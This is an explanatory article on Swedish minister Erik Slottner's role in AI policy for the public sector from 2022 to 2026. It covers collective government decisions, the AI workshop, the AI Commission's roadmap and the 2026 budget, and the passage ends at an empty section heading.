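# Erik Slottner on AI in Swedish public administration and the EU AI Act

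## Who is Erik Slottner, and what could he decide about AI?

Erik Slottner is a Swedish politician from the Christian Democrats, a centre-right party. He served as Minister for Public Administration (*civilminister*) from 18 October 2022 to 4 December 2026. The post was in the Ministry of Finance and covered central government agencies, municipalities and regions, public procurement, consumer affairs and digital policy, including the use of artificial intelligence in the public sector. ChatGPT came out six weeks after he took office, and while he was in office the European Union adopted the AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they carry.

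Slottner could decide very little about AI on his own. The Swedish government makes decisions collectively, and the agencies that might use AI decide their own cases without direction from a minister. He could prepare the government's decisions and argue publicly for what he wanted.

### Career before 2022

Slottner spent his career in party offices and in Stockholm's city hall. He studied political science at Linköping University from 2001 to 2003, then became a political adviser in his party's parliamentary secretariat, according to the Government Offices of Sweden's *CV Erik Slottner* (2023). He chaired the Young Christian Democrats, the party's youth wing, in 2004–2005, then returned to the secretariat until 2009. He served on Stockholm City Council in various roles from 2007 to 2022, becoming deputy leader of the party's group there in 2010 and leading it from 2014. From 2018 to 2022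 he was also vice mayor for elderly care and public safety.

According to Sveriges riksdag's *Erik Slottner (ChrDem)*, Slottner was a substitute member of the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, from 5 February to 24 September 2018, and a deputy member of its committees for the labour market and for EU affairs.

Nothing in the CV points to earlier work on technology. He knew local government much better, and his own statement in the CV also emphasises it. He begins with the strained finances of municipalities and regions and describes his job as getting the levels of government to cooperate. He then adds that "my focus is also on ensuring the effective digitalisation of public administration", with better services and more efficient agencies as the aims. The page does not mention AI, although the Government Offices last updated it on 29 November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. But a short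 CV is weak evidence of his priorities, and in December 2023 the government appointed its AI Commission, a committee to propose national AI policy.

### How digital policy came to him

The previous government, led by the Social Democrats, had a Minister for Energy and Digital Development, Khashayar Farmanbar. Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson's first cabinet, a coalition of Moderates, Christian Democrats and Liberals, took over on 18 October 2022. The Local's *Here are the new ministers in Sweden's next government* (2022) lists its members by ministry, and none had digitalisation in their title.

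TechSverige, the trade association of Swedish technology companies, objected that the new government had no explicit minister for digitalisation. Its head of industrial policy, Christina Ramm-Ericson, wrote in *New government, new opportunities but no minister for digitalization* that this was the first time in many years that a government had lacked one. She could not yet tell how the prime minister had divided Farmanbar's duties. Early statements suggested that Slottner would be responsible for digitalisation, though some parts might have gone to Andreas Carlson, the infrastructure minister. Information security and cybersecurity were moving from the Ministry of Justice to the Ministry of Defence, under Carl-Oskar Bohlin, the Minister for Civil Defence.

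She had been unsure about Slottner's own role, but it was clear by November 2023, when his CV listed digital policy among his five areas of responsibility. As she had observed, responsibility for the field was divided several ways, and it remained so throughout his tenure.

Slottner also had to divide his time between digital policy and many other subjects. The Riksdag's page lists twelve written answers he gave to members between 1 November 2023 and 15 January 2024, and two of them concern AI. The others cover subjects such as postal services, grants to consumer organisations, apprentices in public building contracts and the number of substitutes on municipal councils. One member wanted to debate with him the use of sniffer dogs at postal terminals. This is a small sample from two and a half months, and members of parliament chose the subjects, but it gives an idea of how varied his job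 was.

### Collective decisions and independent agencies

Under Sweden's main constitutional law, the Instrument of Government, the government makes decisions as a whole. Ministers normally meet once a week and decide together, with at least five present. Each minister prepares the matters in their own field, but every ministry whose field a proposal touches must agree to the text before the meeting, so a colleague can delay or weaken it. When a newspaper writes that Slottner "ordered" an agency to do something, the order was almost always a government decision that he had proposed or presented.

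Agencies also limit what a minister can decide. Swedish ministries are small, and agencies outside them do most of the state's daily work, such as paying benefits and collecting tax. The heads of these agencies report to the government as a whole, according to the encyclopedia article *Government of Sweden*, and so not to a single minister. The Instrument of Government also forbids anyone, including the Riksdag, to determine an agency's decision in a particular case where the agency exercises public power over an individual or applies a law. Swedes call a breach of this principle *ministerstyre* (ministerial rule), and the Riksdag's Committee on the Constitution can investigate a minister for it.

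Suppose the Social Insurance Agency used an AI model to pick out benefit claims for closer checks. Slottner could not have told the agency to approve a particular claim or to ignore the model's result for one claimant. The government could have changed the rules for everyone in the same position, by issuing an ordinance or asking the Riksdag to change the law, but Slottner would have needed his colleagues' consent for either.

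He had even less control over local government. Sweden's 290 municipalities and 21 regions have their own elected councils, and they run schools, elderly care and hospitals. The government cannot assign them tasks as it does its agencies. It has to legislate, negotiate or offer money, and most of the money comes without conditions. Sveriges riksdag reports that of the roughly 174 billion kronor in general grants to municipalities in the 2024 state budget, about 168 billion went to equalisation, which evens out differences between rich and poor areas. The councils decide how to spend that money. If Slottner wanted more AI in elderly care, a service he had once run in Stockholm, he therefore had to persuade the councils that ran it.

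### The tools he had

The quickest tool was the government assignment (*regeringsuppdrag*), a formal task that the government gives to an agency, often with a deadline and funding. It needs no vote in the Riksdag unless it requires new funds or new law. On 9 July 2026, for example, the government told the National Cyber Security Centre to coordinate and strengthen work on cybersecurity connected with new AI models. It announced this in *Regeringen agerar för att stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet* (2026), published by Regeringskansliet (the Government Offices, which houses the ministries). The centre belongs to FRA, Sweden's signals intelligence agency, and is not close to Slottner's field, but assignments on AI in ordinary administration took the same form.

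A government inquiry (*utredning*) is much slower. The government writes terms of reference and appoints someone to investigate, usually for a year or more. The report is normally published in a public series known as SOU, and agencies, municipalities and interest groups comment on it. After that, the government decides whether to draft a bill. Slottner was still using inquiries ten days before the election. On 3 September 2026, he and Benjamin Dousa, the minister for development aid and foreign trade, invited the press to hear about new exit terms for agency heads. The same day, the government presented an inquiry into clearer rules for ending an agency head's employment early, in Regeringskansliet's *Utredning om ändrade avgångsvillkor för myndighetschefer* (2026). Any report would go to the next government.

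Money came through the budget bill, which the government submits to the Riksdag each autumn. The Riksdag first sets totals for 27 areas of spending and then divides each total into appropriations. For 2024, it set the totals on 29 November 2023. On 20 December it approved appropriations that included some 900 million kronor for the National Government Service Centre, which provides shared services to other agencies. The government then attaches goals and conditions to each agency's money in an annual letter. Slottner could ask for AI funds in this process, but he had to persuade the finance minister, and Kristersson's three parties needed the votes of the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party outside the cabinet, to pass a budget.

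Slottner also answered questions from parliament. Any member of the Riksdag can put a written question to a minister, who replies in a signed public document, or submit an interpellation, which the minister answers in a debate in the chamber. The government decides which minister replies. When the Green member Rasmus Ling asked Kristersson about a pay directive in December 2023, the question went to Slottner. Slottner gave two answers on AI that winter. Daniel Helldén of the Greens had asked when the Riksdag would hear about the AI Commission and who would sit on it. Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist of the Centre Party, who took over AI policy herself three years later, had asked which international collaborations on regulating AI Sweden had joined.

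A written answer doesn't change any rules, but it puts a position on record under the minister's name. Civil servants draft these answers, and the minister speaks for the government as well as for himself, so they are weaker evidence of Slottner's personal convictions than an interview or opinion article would be.

### Digg, IMY and PTS

Much of the practical work on AI in the public sector fell to agencies with their own expertise. Digg, the Agency for Digital Government, guides the public sector on digitalisation. IMY, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection, supervises data protection, so its reading of the law matters to any agency that wants to process personal data with an AI system. PTS, the Swedish Post and Telecom Authority, oversees postal services and electronic communications, and a government inquiry proposed making it the lead supervisor under the AI Act.

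IMY, the supervisor, belongs to the Ministry of Justice. Slottner could take up the question of how agencies should handle personal data in AI projects, but a colleague was responsible for IMY and much of the legislation.

### What belonged to other ministers

Other ministers were also responsible for several of the most contested or expensive parts of AI policy. Gunnar Strömmer, the Minister for Justice, oversaw the police, including their use of AI. Lotta Edholm was responsible for higher education and research, and Ebba Busch, the leader of Slottner's own party, for energy and business. All three still held these posts on 17 September 2026, when the cabinet's last regular term ended, according to the list of ministers accompanying Regeringskansliet's *Statsministern leder en övergångsregering* (2026). The Ministry of Health and Social Affairs was responsible for healthcare and social insurance,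 according to Government Offices of Sweden, so hospitals' use of AI and the agency in the benefits example above were also mainly other ministers' responsibility.

Slottner's area was how public bodies such as tax offices and municipalities used AI, along with the general digital rules around it. Computing power for Swedish companies was industrial policy. When the company Sferical opened a new supercomputer built on Nvidia technology on 15 October 2026, the minister who attended was Busch, as announced in Regeringskansliet's *Ebba Busch deltar på lanseringen av superdator* (2026).

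Slottner's post had the advantage of covering agencies, municipalities and digital policy. He could therefore raise a problem that several ministries shared, though he needed their help to solve it.

### The change of government in 2026

Slottner's tenure ended after the election of 13 September 2026. Xinhua's *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda* (2026) reports that the Social Democrats, the Left Party, the Greens and the Centre Party won 176 of the 349 seats, three more than the parties behind Kristersson. Four days after the election, Kristersson asked to resign. The speaker of the Riksdag discharged him and all his ministers, who stayed on as a caretaker government, Regeringskansliet announced. By convention, a caretaker government deals with current business and avoids contested new proposals. Slottner therefore had little room to start anything new on AI during the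 eleven more weeks he kept his title.

The four parties with the larger total talked for more than two months without agreeing. The Centre Party then changed sides and backed Kristersson, and the Riksdag approved him for another term on 30 November. The cabinet he presented on 4 December consists of the Moderates, the Centre Party, the Christian Democrats and the Liberals. Together they hold only 136 seats, which is enough because, according to *Government of Sweden*, a nominee for prime minister fails only if at least 175 members vote against.

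Land's *Här är alla ministrar i nya regeringen 2026* (2026) gives the full list of new ministers, which includes neither Slottner nor anyone with his old title. The Ministry of Finance now has two ministers instead of three. Elisabeth Svantesson remains finance minister, and Niklas Wykman remains responsible for financial markets. Slottner's party stayed in government, with Busch as foreign minister. Andreas Carlson, the Christian Democrat who Ramm-Ericson said in 2022 might share responsibility for digital policy, is also not on the list.

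AI policy went to Thand Ringqvist, by now leader of the Centre Party, who became minister for business and deputy prime minister. Viggo Cavling (2026), in *Nya näringsministern*, an analysis for the business news site Realtid, reported that she has special responsibility for AI and space. She told him that she considered AI this government's most important issue, on a par with cutting emissions, and that it had to shape all of the government's work. Responsibility for AI moved from a junior post in the Ministry of Finance to a party leader who also handles industrial policy. That gives AI more weight in the cabinet, but it may also shift attention towards companies and growth and away from the agencies and municipalities that had been Slottner's concern. The government was one day old, so it was too early to know.

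Neither Land's list nor Cavling's report names a minister responsible for the digitalisation of public agencies. That responsibility could have moved with AI to Thand Ringqvist or stayed in the Ministry of Finance. Neither source mentions a next post for Slottner.

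## How did Slottner want public agencies to use AI, and what did he say about the risks?

Slottner wanted agencies, municipalities and regions to use far more AI, mainly to free up staff time and give people quicker service. He expected some mistakes. When members of the Riksdag asked him about risks, he usually pointed to existing laws, the support available from expert agencies, and the duty of each agency's management to follow the law.

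### His arguments for AI in government

Slottner wanted public agencies to use AI primarily to become more efficient. "AI has great potential to streamline the public sector", he said in Government Offices of Sweden's *Sweden leading the way in artificial intelligence* (2025), published that September. He thought AI could particularly help municipalities and regions with shrinking populations, because less paperwork would leave staff more time for their main work. The government applied similar reasoning to the whole country in its national AI strategy, Regeringskansliet's *Sveriges AI-strategi* (2026), which it adopted in February 2026. Because the share of older people is growing and the share of working age is falling, public bodies have to become more efficient to keep up their services without higher costs. The strategy puts the possible savings at many billions of kronor a year, but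 cites only unnamed "earlier calculations".

The September article also describes how public bodies were already using AI. The Forest Agency was using image recognition to find spruces infested with bark beetles. The Pensions Agency had a chatbot called Penni for general questions, and Nacka, a municipality outside Stockholm, was testing transcription tools so that its social workers could spend less time on documentation. The Social Insurance Agency and the Public Employment Service were using AI to help process cases, where a mistake can cost someone their income. Slottner's argument about saving time applies equally to finding infested trees and processing benefit claims, although benefit claims need much stronger safeguards.

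Slottner also connected AI with crime-fighting. On 18 June 2025, in a set of slides titled *Integritetsbevarande metoder*, he listed crime-fighting, smarter AI systems and better welfare services among the gains from sharing more data between public bodies. Two months earlier he had visited AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, in Linköping. According to AI Sweden's *AI for societal benefit* (2025), the meeting covered a project to turn all the data connected with a crime into a "digital virtual witness" that an investigator could question aloud through a language model.

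The meeting also covered Svea, a prototype chatbot that 55 municipalities, regions and agencies were developing together. Svea had 6,000 registered users, and 85 per cent of them reported time savings, better quality and greater job satisfaction. This is weak evidence for savings on the scale the government hoped for, because it relies on users' impressions of a prototype and was passed on by an organisation that promotes it.

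In February 2026 he added a geopolitical argument. When the government presented its strategy, he said in the Swedish Ministry of Finance's *Sweden’s first comprehensive AI strategy aims for top-10 ranking* (2026) that wider use of new technology could improve welfare and "increase our technological independence". On 25 February, he wrote in an answer to parliament, Finansdepartementet's *Förutsättningar för ökad AI-användning inom offentlig sektor* (2026), that there were risks in not using AI. If Sweden and its public administration fell behind, he argued, other countries and actors might decide how AI developed and which values shaped it.

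The Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) had already made a more modest version of this argument. In a 2025 report on its own AI work, the agency listed discrimination and poor transparency among the risks of AI, and warned that it could fall behind in skills and in its ability to meet society's needs if it stayed passive. That is plausible, since an agency that never tries AI will have few people who can judge it. Slottner's version is harder to accept, because using a foreign company's model doesn't give an agency any control over how the company trains it. The strategy includes a more direct remedy, which is to adapt language models with Swedish material so that Swedish values and usage have more influence on what they produce.

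### The exchange with Malin Östh

In December 2025 the government gave more than a hundred agencies and universities new assignments on AI. *Over a hundred AI gifts before Christmas* (2025), a comment by the trade association TechSverige, explains that the agencies had to report on how they could increase their capacity to use AI and new technology through data-driven work. Universities had to report on AI in their courses. The assignments did not require anyone to install a particular system.

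Malin Östh of the Left Party challenged Slottner about this on 18 February 2026, in Riksdagen's *Förutsättningar för ökad AI-användning inom offentlig sektor* (2026). She wrote that several of the agencies handled very sensitive data, yet the state would not pay for any training. Citing Swedish Radio, she quoted his remark from when he presented the assignment: "We will see some mistakes and errors here and there." Her party wanted concrete proposals for regulation and an analysis of what happens when the technology fails. She also mentioned research suggesting that generative AI could harm women's jobs and wages most, and a union's argument that digitalisation works best when the affected staff have a say. She asked how he would ensure that the agencies had the skills and conditions to use AI lawfully and efficiently.

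Slottner replied a week later, on the last day allowed. After his point about the risk of not using AI, he wrote that the government's assignments in recent years had also stressed ethics, security and non-discrimination. He then listed the support on offer: an AI workshop that the Social Insurance Agency and the Tax Agency were to set up, a stronger sandbox at IMY, and guidelines on generative AI from Digg and IMY. He ended by saying he had great confidence in the agencies' ability to act lawfully and efficiently.

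He answered the part about legal conditions fairly well. The guidelines and the sandbox both deal with data protection, and agencies could already use them. He was much weaker on skills. His main offer was the workshop, which would become a centre of expertise, but even a limited version was not due until July. He did not respond to the point about money for training or explain how anyone would check that an agency had enough skill before it used AI on sensitive data. He also did not address women's jobs or the influence of staff, though Östh had raised these only as background to her question.

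He also did not return to his remark about mistakes. The remark was realistic, but someone who loses money through one of those mistakes needs to know how to get it corrected. The strategy, adopted the week before, is more specific on this than his answer. It requires agencies to design decision support so that people can understand, examine and appeal decisions.

Östh had reason to worry about skills. *Är myndigheterna rustade för AI-transformationen?* (Birath, 2024), a survey of Sweden's largest agencies for the graduate union Akavia, found that just over half used AI and the rest planned to. The agencies differed widely in whether they had a strategic plan and in the training they offered staff. Agencies that Digg surveyed in 2024 named lack of time and money as the biggest obstacles to becoming more data-driven, followed by gaps in skills. Guidelines don't give agencies more time or money,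 though the workshop might if it spares them work that each would otherwise do alone.

### Guidelines and advice on the law

Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text, images or other material on request. The government assigned Digg and IMY to write guidelines for using generative AI in public administration, which they had done by September 2025. According to Slottner's answer to Östh, the guidelines cover information security, ethics, data protection and the processing of personal data.

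A case officer who pastes a medical certificate into a public chatbot may be sending sensitive personal data to an outside company. If the officer then relies on the chatbot's summary without reading the certificate, a detail the chatbot made up could end up in a decision. Guidelines can warn staff about both problems, but each agency still has to work out whether a particular use is lawful.

The ministries later tightened their own rules for staff. In October 2026, *Regeringskansliet uppges spärra AI-tjänster* (Dagens PS, 2026) reported that the Government Offices would restrict ChatGPT and Claude from the following Monday, citing internal information that Swedish Radio had obtained. Staff had to use approved tools instead, according to *Sverige strammer inn på KI* (Jørgenrud, 2026). This is compatible with Slottner's wish for more AI in government, since employees could still use the approved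 tools, but they had to give up two of the best-known services.

The IMY sandbox helps with individual projects. A public body brings an idea to IMY and discusses the data protection questions before putting the system into use. IMY publishes its conclusions so that others with the same problem can use them. For example, a municipality that wanted to record and transcribe meetings between social workers and clients could ask IMY what legal basis it needs, how long it may keep the recordings and who may see them.

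Slottner wrote to Rashid Farivar of the Sweden Democrats on 26 November 2025 that companies as well as municipalities can take part in IMY's regulatory sandbox, in Finansdepartementet's *Uppföljning av regeringens arbete med AI-kommissionens färdplan för Sverige* (2025). The government was proposing more money for the sandbox in its 2026 budget. The government's AI strategy describes regulatory sandboxes in general as a way to test products with temporary exemptions from certain rules, but Slottner described IMY's only as a place for testing and advice. A participant would therefore gain a better understanding of the law but no exemption from it. IMY can probably work this closely with only a few projects at a time, so the published conclusions may matter more than the number of participants.

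### The AI workshop

The workshop was the largest of these measures, with 200 million kronor for 2026. In July 2025 the government asked the Social Insurance Agency and the Tax Agency to investigate how it could work, and on 8 January 2026 it told them to build it. Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Försäkringskassan och Skatteverket att etablera en AI-verkstad* (2026) required them to have a limited version in use by 1 July 2026, with whatever services they judged possible under current law, and to submit a report by 13 January 2027. Finance minister Elisabeth Svantesson signed the decision.

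Both agencies had already invested heavily in computing infrastructure, and the workshop would let other public bodies benefit from it. According to *Målet för AI-verkstaden*, published by the Tax Agency (Skatteverket), a municipality or agency would first try a service in a controlled environment that logs what happens and protects the data. It could then judge whether the service was suitable for casework or supervision, and find faults before they affected anyone. The workshop would also offer quality-assured services and legal guidance. The two agencies proposed building it in stages over five years. Slottner gave the basic reason in a podcast interview before the strategy came out. According to the IT consultancy HiQ's summary, *Digitalization, AI and the Future of Sweden*, he wanted public bodies to develop shared AI models so that each authority would not have to build its own.

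The workshop had a first result by the summer of 2026, a pilot with Mörbylånga, a small municipality on the island of Öland. OECD's *AI verkstaden* (2026), a 20 July entry in its AI policy database, reports that municipal staff tested a service that masks personal data. The pilot confirmed that a local body could get secure access, and it let the organisers try out the technical, legal and contractual steps. Users found the service easier to adopt but needed support. The organisers also ran into unclear law, limits on data sharing and doubts about cloud services hosted outside the EU. Mörbylånga is a useful test because small municipalities are the least able to do this alone. But the OECD entry gives no figures for time saved or the number of users, and the pilot covered one narrow service in one municipality, far less than a national system would.

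The industry mainly objected that the state might compete with private suppliers. TechSverige's *Long-term strong digitization and AI development* (2025) supported a workshop that would help public bodies with procurement, law and coordination, but opposed "parallel public solutions" where companies could do the job. In January, the government told the two agencies to consult business, among others, and the agencies planned to combine a state-controlled cloud with approved private resources. Much still depends on who develops the workshop's services. If companies build most of them, the workshop could make their work easier, because they would no longer have to meet a different specification for every customer.

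Dependence on American suppliers was a related problem. Slottner discussed the need for Swedish and European cloud services in the interview that HiQ summarised. In 2026 Hanna Gunnarsson of the Left Party asked how he would keep agencies' information out of the control of American technology companies. He replied in Finansdepartementet's *Myndigheters beroende av amerikanska molntjänster* (2026) that public bodies needed various IT solutions, including cloud services, and that each state agency's management was responsible for running the agency efficiently and lawfully. That is correct under Swedish law, but an agency on its own has little power over a large foreign supplier. In University of Gothenburg's *Three voices on: AI and democracy*, David Suh, a legal adviser at IMY, also named lock-in to particular suppliers as a risk of AI in public authorities.

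### Sharing data while protecting people

Slottner's slides of June 2025 presented a government inquiry, numbered Fi 2025:07, into privacy-enhancing technologies. These are methods that let public bodies share or analyse data without revealing protected details, such as personal information or business secrets. Slottner wrote that they "wash" the data, and he gave three examples:

- Anonymisation removes whatever could identify a person, so that nobody can trace a record back to them.
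- Pseudonymisation replaces names and identity numbers with codes. Whoever holds the key can still work out who is who.
- Synthetic data consist of invented records with statistical patterns similar to those in the real ones.

For example, a region could use synthetic patient records to develop a model that predicts demand for hospital beds, without giving the developers anyone's medical history.

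The inquiry had to analyse when such methods could work and whether one or more agencies should provide shared technical services. It also had to propose an advisory function and any changes in the law. The AI Commission had mainly called for research and guidance, and Slottner told Farivar that the government wanted to prepare for actual use.

He regarded these methods as crucial for combining innovation with privacy. They can help a good deal with research and planning, but less with some of the other purposes he listed. Anonymised data may help police or benefit fraud investigators find a pattern, but they eventually need to identify individuals. Removing more detail makes data safer but usually less useful, and someone may still be able to identify a person by combining several harmless-looking facts.

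### Fraud checks and the people they affect

The dispute over the Social Insurance Agency's use of AI to detect incorrect payments went to another minister, Anna Tenje, who was responsible for social insurance. Isabell Mixter of the Left Party asked her whether she would act on repeated reports of flaws in the system. In her reply of 5 February 2025, in Socialdepartementet's *Försäkringskassans användning av AI* (2025), Tenje wrote that the welfare systems were incorrectly paying out an estimated 15–20 billion kronor a year, and that about half of this was suspected to be deliberate. She said the agency therefore used data analysis to select cases with a high risk of error, and that a member of staff always checked a selected case before any decision because it might contain no error.

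Tenje mentioned other protections too. The Riksdag had given the agency explicit legal support for using personal data in such checks, and anyone who felt discriminated against could complain to the Equality Ombudsman. The government had told the agency to report on its AI work by 2 June 2025 and to analyse ethical, legal and security risks where relevant. Tenje did not announce any investigation of the reported flaws, and she assumed that the agency was applying the law correctly.

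Manual checks are an important safeguard because they stop a risk score from cancelling a benefit by itself, but they don't ensure that the selection is fair. If a model selects people from one group more often than the group's actual errors justify, they face more investigations and perhaps longer waits, even when staff decide every case correctly. People who don't know why the agency selected them will also find it hard to complain of discrimination.

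AI can also affect ordinary benefit decisions. The left-wing weekly Flamman described a tool that helps staff interpret medical certificates when young people with diagnoses such as ADHD or autism apply for activity compensation, a benefit for people whose health limits their ability to work. The project leader, Hedda Stillberg, called it "teamwork" between AI and the case officer. As an example of the difficulty, she said it is hard to know what the word "tired" means for a person's stamina and capacity. An officer who accepts the tool's interpretation too readily could misjudge a claim and would still be formally responsible for the decision.

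Fackförbundet ST (2025), a union for state employees, wanted stronger protection for individuals' rights, especially privacy. In its June response to the AI Commission's roadmap, it called the proposals in this area far from sufficient and asked for a full account of the consequences for the public sector. On 3 September 2026, the government appointed an investigator to analyse how the principle of public access to official documents should apply when agencies use AI, according to Regeringskansliet's *Tillämpningen av offentlighetsprincipen analyseras med anledning av ökad användning av AI* (2026). The principle gives Swedes a constitutional right to see official documents, which journalists often use to find out how agencies reach their decisions.

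### Consumers, deepfakes and existential risk

Outside public administration, Slottner again preferred to start from existing rules. Anna-Belle Strömberg of the Social Democrats asked whether he would take any initiative to protect consumers in markets where companies use AI. Slottner (2025) replied on 2 July 2025, in *Konsumentskydd i en AI-driven marknad*, that the laws on marketing and product safety already applied to AI. He also referred to the EU's revised product safety rules and the Digital Fairness Act, which he expected the European Commission to propose in 2026. He did not announce a new Swedish law specifically on AI.

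According to HiQ, Slottner said in the podcast interview that generative AI could become a factor in the 2026 election, partly through disinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video). He did not expect AI and digitalisation to be among the voters' main issues.

The government wrote in the national strategy that it needs to take seriously the worry that people will use AI inappropriately, that it will harm jobs or that it will "lead to existential risks" in the future. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. This passage is about digital inclusion, and the measures that follow are guidance, information about existing rules and a basic understanding of how to use AI safely. Those may help an anxious user, but they would not prevent a catastrophe. Kristersson and Slottner wrote in their jointly signed foreword that ignorance of how AI works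 can make people worry about leaving too much responsibility to it. They proposed education as the remedy and added that braking had never been a recipe for success.

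## What happened to the AI Commission's 75 proposals?

The government acted on many of the AI Commission's larger proposals, but later than the commission wanted and with much less money. The task force that was supposed to drive the work from the Prime Minister's Office does not appear in the government's action plan. Slottner received the proposals, defended the government's progress in parliament and, with the prime minister, signed the foreword to the AI strategy that followed. He did not give a number when a member of the Riksdag asked him how many of the 75 proposals were finished.

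### The commission and its diagnosis

The government appointed the commission on 7 December 2023 to propose ways of strengthening the development and use of AI in Sweden. Its chair, Carl-Henric Svanberg, had been chief executive of the lock maker Assa Abloy and of the telecoms company Ericsson. The ten other members included two professors, an information security specialist and Martin Svensson, the managing director of AI Sweden. The commission also brought in seven senior experts, including Ericsson's chief executive, Börje Ekholm, and the heads of the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency. It later proposed that these two agencies run the AI workshop.

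The AI Commission's deadline was 1 July 2025, but it finished more than seven months early because it thought the decisions were urgent. It also used AI to translate its report of nearly 70,000 words into English. The translation took a few days and needed little human editing.

The AI Commission (2024) concluded in its *Roadmap for Sweden* that the country was falling behind. Its main evidence was the Global AI Index, a ranking of 83 countries by Tortoise Media, in which Sweden fell from 17th in 2023 to 25th in 2024. Sweden's worst result was 57th for government strategy.

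The index is a rough measure. The commission acknowledged that Tortoise had changed its method in a way that hurt small countries. Sweden still fell further than Denmark and Finland. The score for government strategy also depends partly on whether a country has an AI strategy, an AI minister and a strategy signed at the highest level, so a government can climb the ranking just by publishing documents. The commission wrote that a better ranking was not an end in itself, but it wanted to use the index to measure progress.

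The commission traced the problem mainly to weak central leadership. It argued that Sweden's independent agencies work well in normal times, but that a technology affecting every sector at once may need more central control for a while. It also criticised the rules on sharing data, which many officials found so unclear that they would rather drop an AI project than risk breaking the law.

### What it proposed and what it would cost

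The commission wanted a task force in the Prime Minister's Office, led by a state secretary (one of the most senior political officials in a ministry). The group would cost 35 million kronor a year. It would prepare an AI strategy for the government to adopt in spring 2025 and then check each year what the ministries had done.

All the proposals together would cost 11.5 billion kronor over five years and 16.7 billion over ten. Other totals were also in circulation, such as the 12.5 billion over five years in Ericsson's *AI Commission delivers urgent roadmap to Swedish Government* (2024). The largest items over five years, according to the commission's own cost table, were:

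- 3.3 billion for research, including centres of excellence and research schools for 600 doctoral students.
- 2.2 billion for the public sector, nearly all of it for the AI workshop.
- 2.1 billion for skills, including adult education, public libraries and training for university teachers.
- 1.5 billion for computing power, including Sweden's share of an "AI factory", a centre where smaller companies can get computing power and help.

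The commission estimated costs for only 24 of the 75 proposals and set aside a standard sum for 12 inquiries. It expected most of the others to cost nothing extra. It was convinced that the proposals together would bring large savings and higher growth, but gave no total for these benefits because it did not consider the available estimates reliable. Slottner therefore had a precise cost figure to take to the finance minister but no comparable figure for the benefits.

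### The handover

Svanberg handed the roadmap to Slottner at a press conference on 26 November 2024. Slottner's first response was friendly but noncommittal. He said Sweden had to take the lead in AI and it would be "extremely interesting to read these proposals", according to the Swedish Ministry of Finance's *AI Commission has presented proposals to the Government*. He, Svanberg and Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson also took part in a seminar about the report at the Stockholm School of Economics.

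The commission wanted faster action. In its press conference slides, AI-kommissionen asked the government to set up the task force at once, start the 12 inquiries and approve the other 63 proposals in the spring budget of 2025. It added that everything was feasible. Svensson also called for urgent action that day, in AI Sweden's *The Swedish Government's AI Commission submits its final report* (2024).

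Computer Weekly's *Swedish commission delivers roadmap to drive artificial intelligence reforms* reported that the government had endorsed the roadmap and a €1.5 billion increase in AI spending. The commission had wanted roughly that amount over ten years. The ministry's announcement contained no promise of that increase.

The government then sent the roadmap out for comment. In its reply, TechSverige complained that this had mostly delayed the work. The association had suggested keeping the commission on to speed up the most important proposals, but the government did not. In June, Svensson's organisation, AI Sweden (2025), asked for clearer priorities, and he repeated that success would require political leadership. SKR, which represents municipalities and regions, agreed that poor leadership was a central weakness and wanted a more ambitious strategy.

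Other replies criticised the roadmap itself. Örebro universitet objected that only 13 of the 75 proposals concerned skills, and also wanted more support for basic research. Skills had a similarly low share of the money, about 18 per cent.

### From the research bill to the digitalisation strategy

The government adopted its research bill in December 2024, within weeks of receiving the commission's roadmap. The bill included clusters of excellence, research schools in AI and more money for Advanced Digitalisation, an innovation programme for industry. Slottner later listed it first among the decisions that had taken the commission's proposals forward. The roadmap probably came too late to have much influence on the bill, though the ministries may have already known some of the commission's ideas.

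The bill included some similar measures on a smaller scale. The Swedish Research Council was to run a programme of excellence clusters and research schools with at least 100 million kronor a year for AI, according to the government's *Handlingsplan för Sveriges AI-strategi*, the action plan that accompanied the AI strategy. The commission had asked for 540 million a year for its centres of excellence and research schools. AI also received other research money, including part of the 570 million or more for Advanced Digitalisation in 2026, a programme that also covers other technology.

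The commission had hoped for money in the 2025 spring budget. The action plan mentions only one item from that budget, a contribution to a media literacy programme whose funding rose by 2 million kronor a year.

In May 2025 the government adopted a digitalisation strategy for 2025–2030, which Slottner said built partly on the commission's conclusions. Hyperight's *Mining Modern Gold* describes the strategy's aim as making Sweden a global leader in the digital transition by 2030. Slottner singled out two of its AI measures, assignments to agencies and guidance on generative AI for the public sector. Digg and IMY had already delivered guidelines on generative AI in January, so the guidance was hardly a response to the roadmap.

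The assignments came closer to what the commission wanted. It had proposed that every agency report on its work with AI, and in 2025 the government asked 25 agencies to do so. The broader round of assignments followed in December.

In June, TechSverige's *The government has received the roadmap and consultation responses* (2025) welcomed Slottner's new inquiry into privacy-enhancing technologies, but said it was "time to move from words to action". The government responded mainly in its autumn budget.

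### The 2026 budget

The government proposed 479 million kronor for AI and data in 2026 and planned for about 500 million a year from 2027 to 2030. The total of about 2.5 billion over five years is a little over a fifth of what the commission had asked for. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the government financed research separately. Without research, the commission's request comes to 8.2 billion, and the government's package covers about 30 per cent of it. The actual share may be lower, since the package also included items that the commission had not priced, such as digitisation at the National Archives.

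The AI workshop had the best start. The commission had asked for 145 million kronor in the first year and 500 million a year after that. In its decision to establish the workshop, the government planned to provide 200 million for 2026 and the same amount each year to 2030. This was more than the commission had requested for the first year, but would be less than half of what it had requested over five years.

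Sweden also increased its contributions to projects in the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, by less than the commission proposed. Vinnova's *Sweden steps up European effort on AI, cybersecurity and digitalisation* (2026) puts the increase at 100 million kronor a year for six years. The commission had wanted 210 million in the first year and 160 million a year afterwards. The National Library received 40 million for AI, partly to develop Swedish language models, according to CENL's *Strengthening Swedish AI* (2026).

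AI Sweden praised the budget in *Government's AI investments mark a first step* (2025) for funding several of the commission's proposals, especially the workshop. The industry group TechSverige welcomed the money in *A workshop, a factory and a bigger sandbox* (2025) but asked in the headline whether that was all AI needed.

Slottner in effect replied by pointing to what the government had already done. On 6 October 2025, in *Överlämning av utredningen om AI-förordningen* (Slottner 2025), he listed seven AI reforms from the term, including the commission itself, research funding, the digitalisation strategy and an "AI secretariat". He gave no details of the secretariat there. It may have taken on some of the coordination that the commission wanted, but its name alone does not show that it was in the Prime Minister's Office or had any authority over other ministries.

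### Rashid Farivar asks for a count

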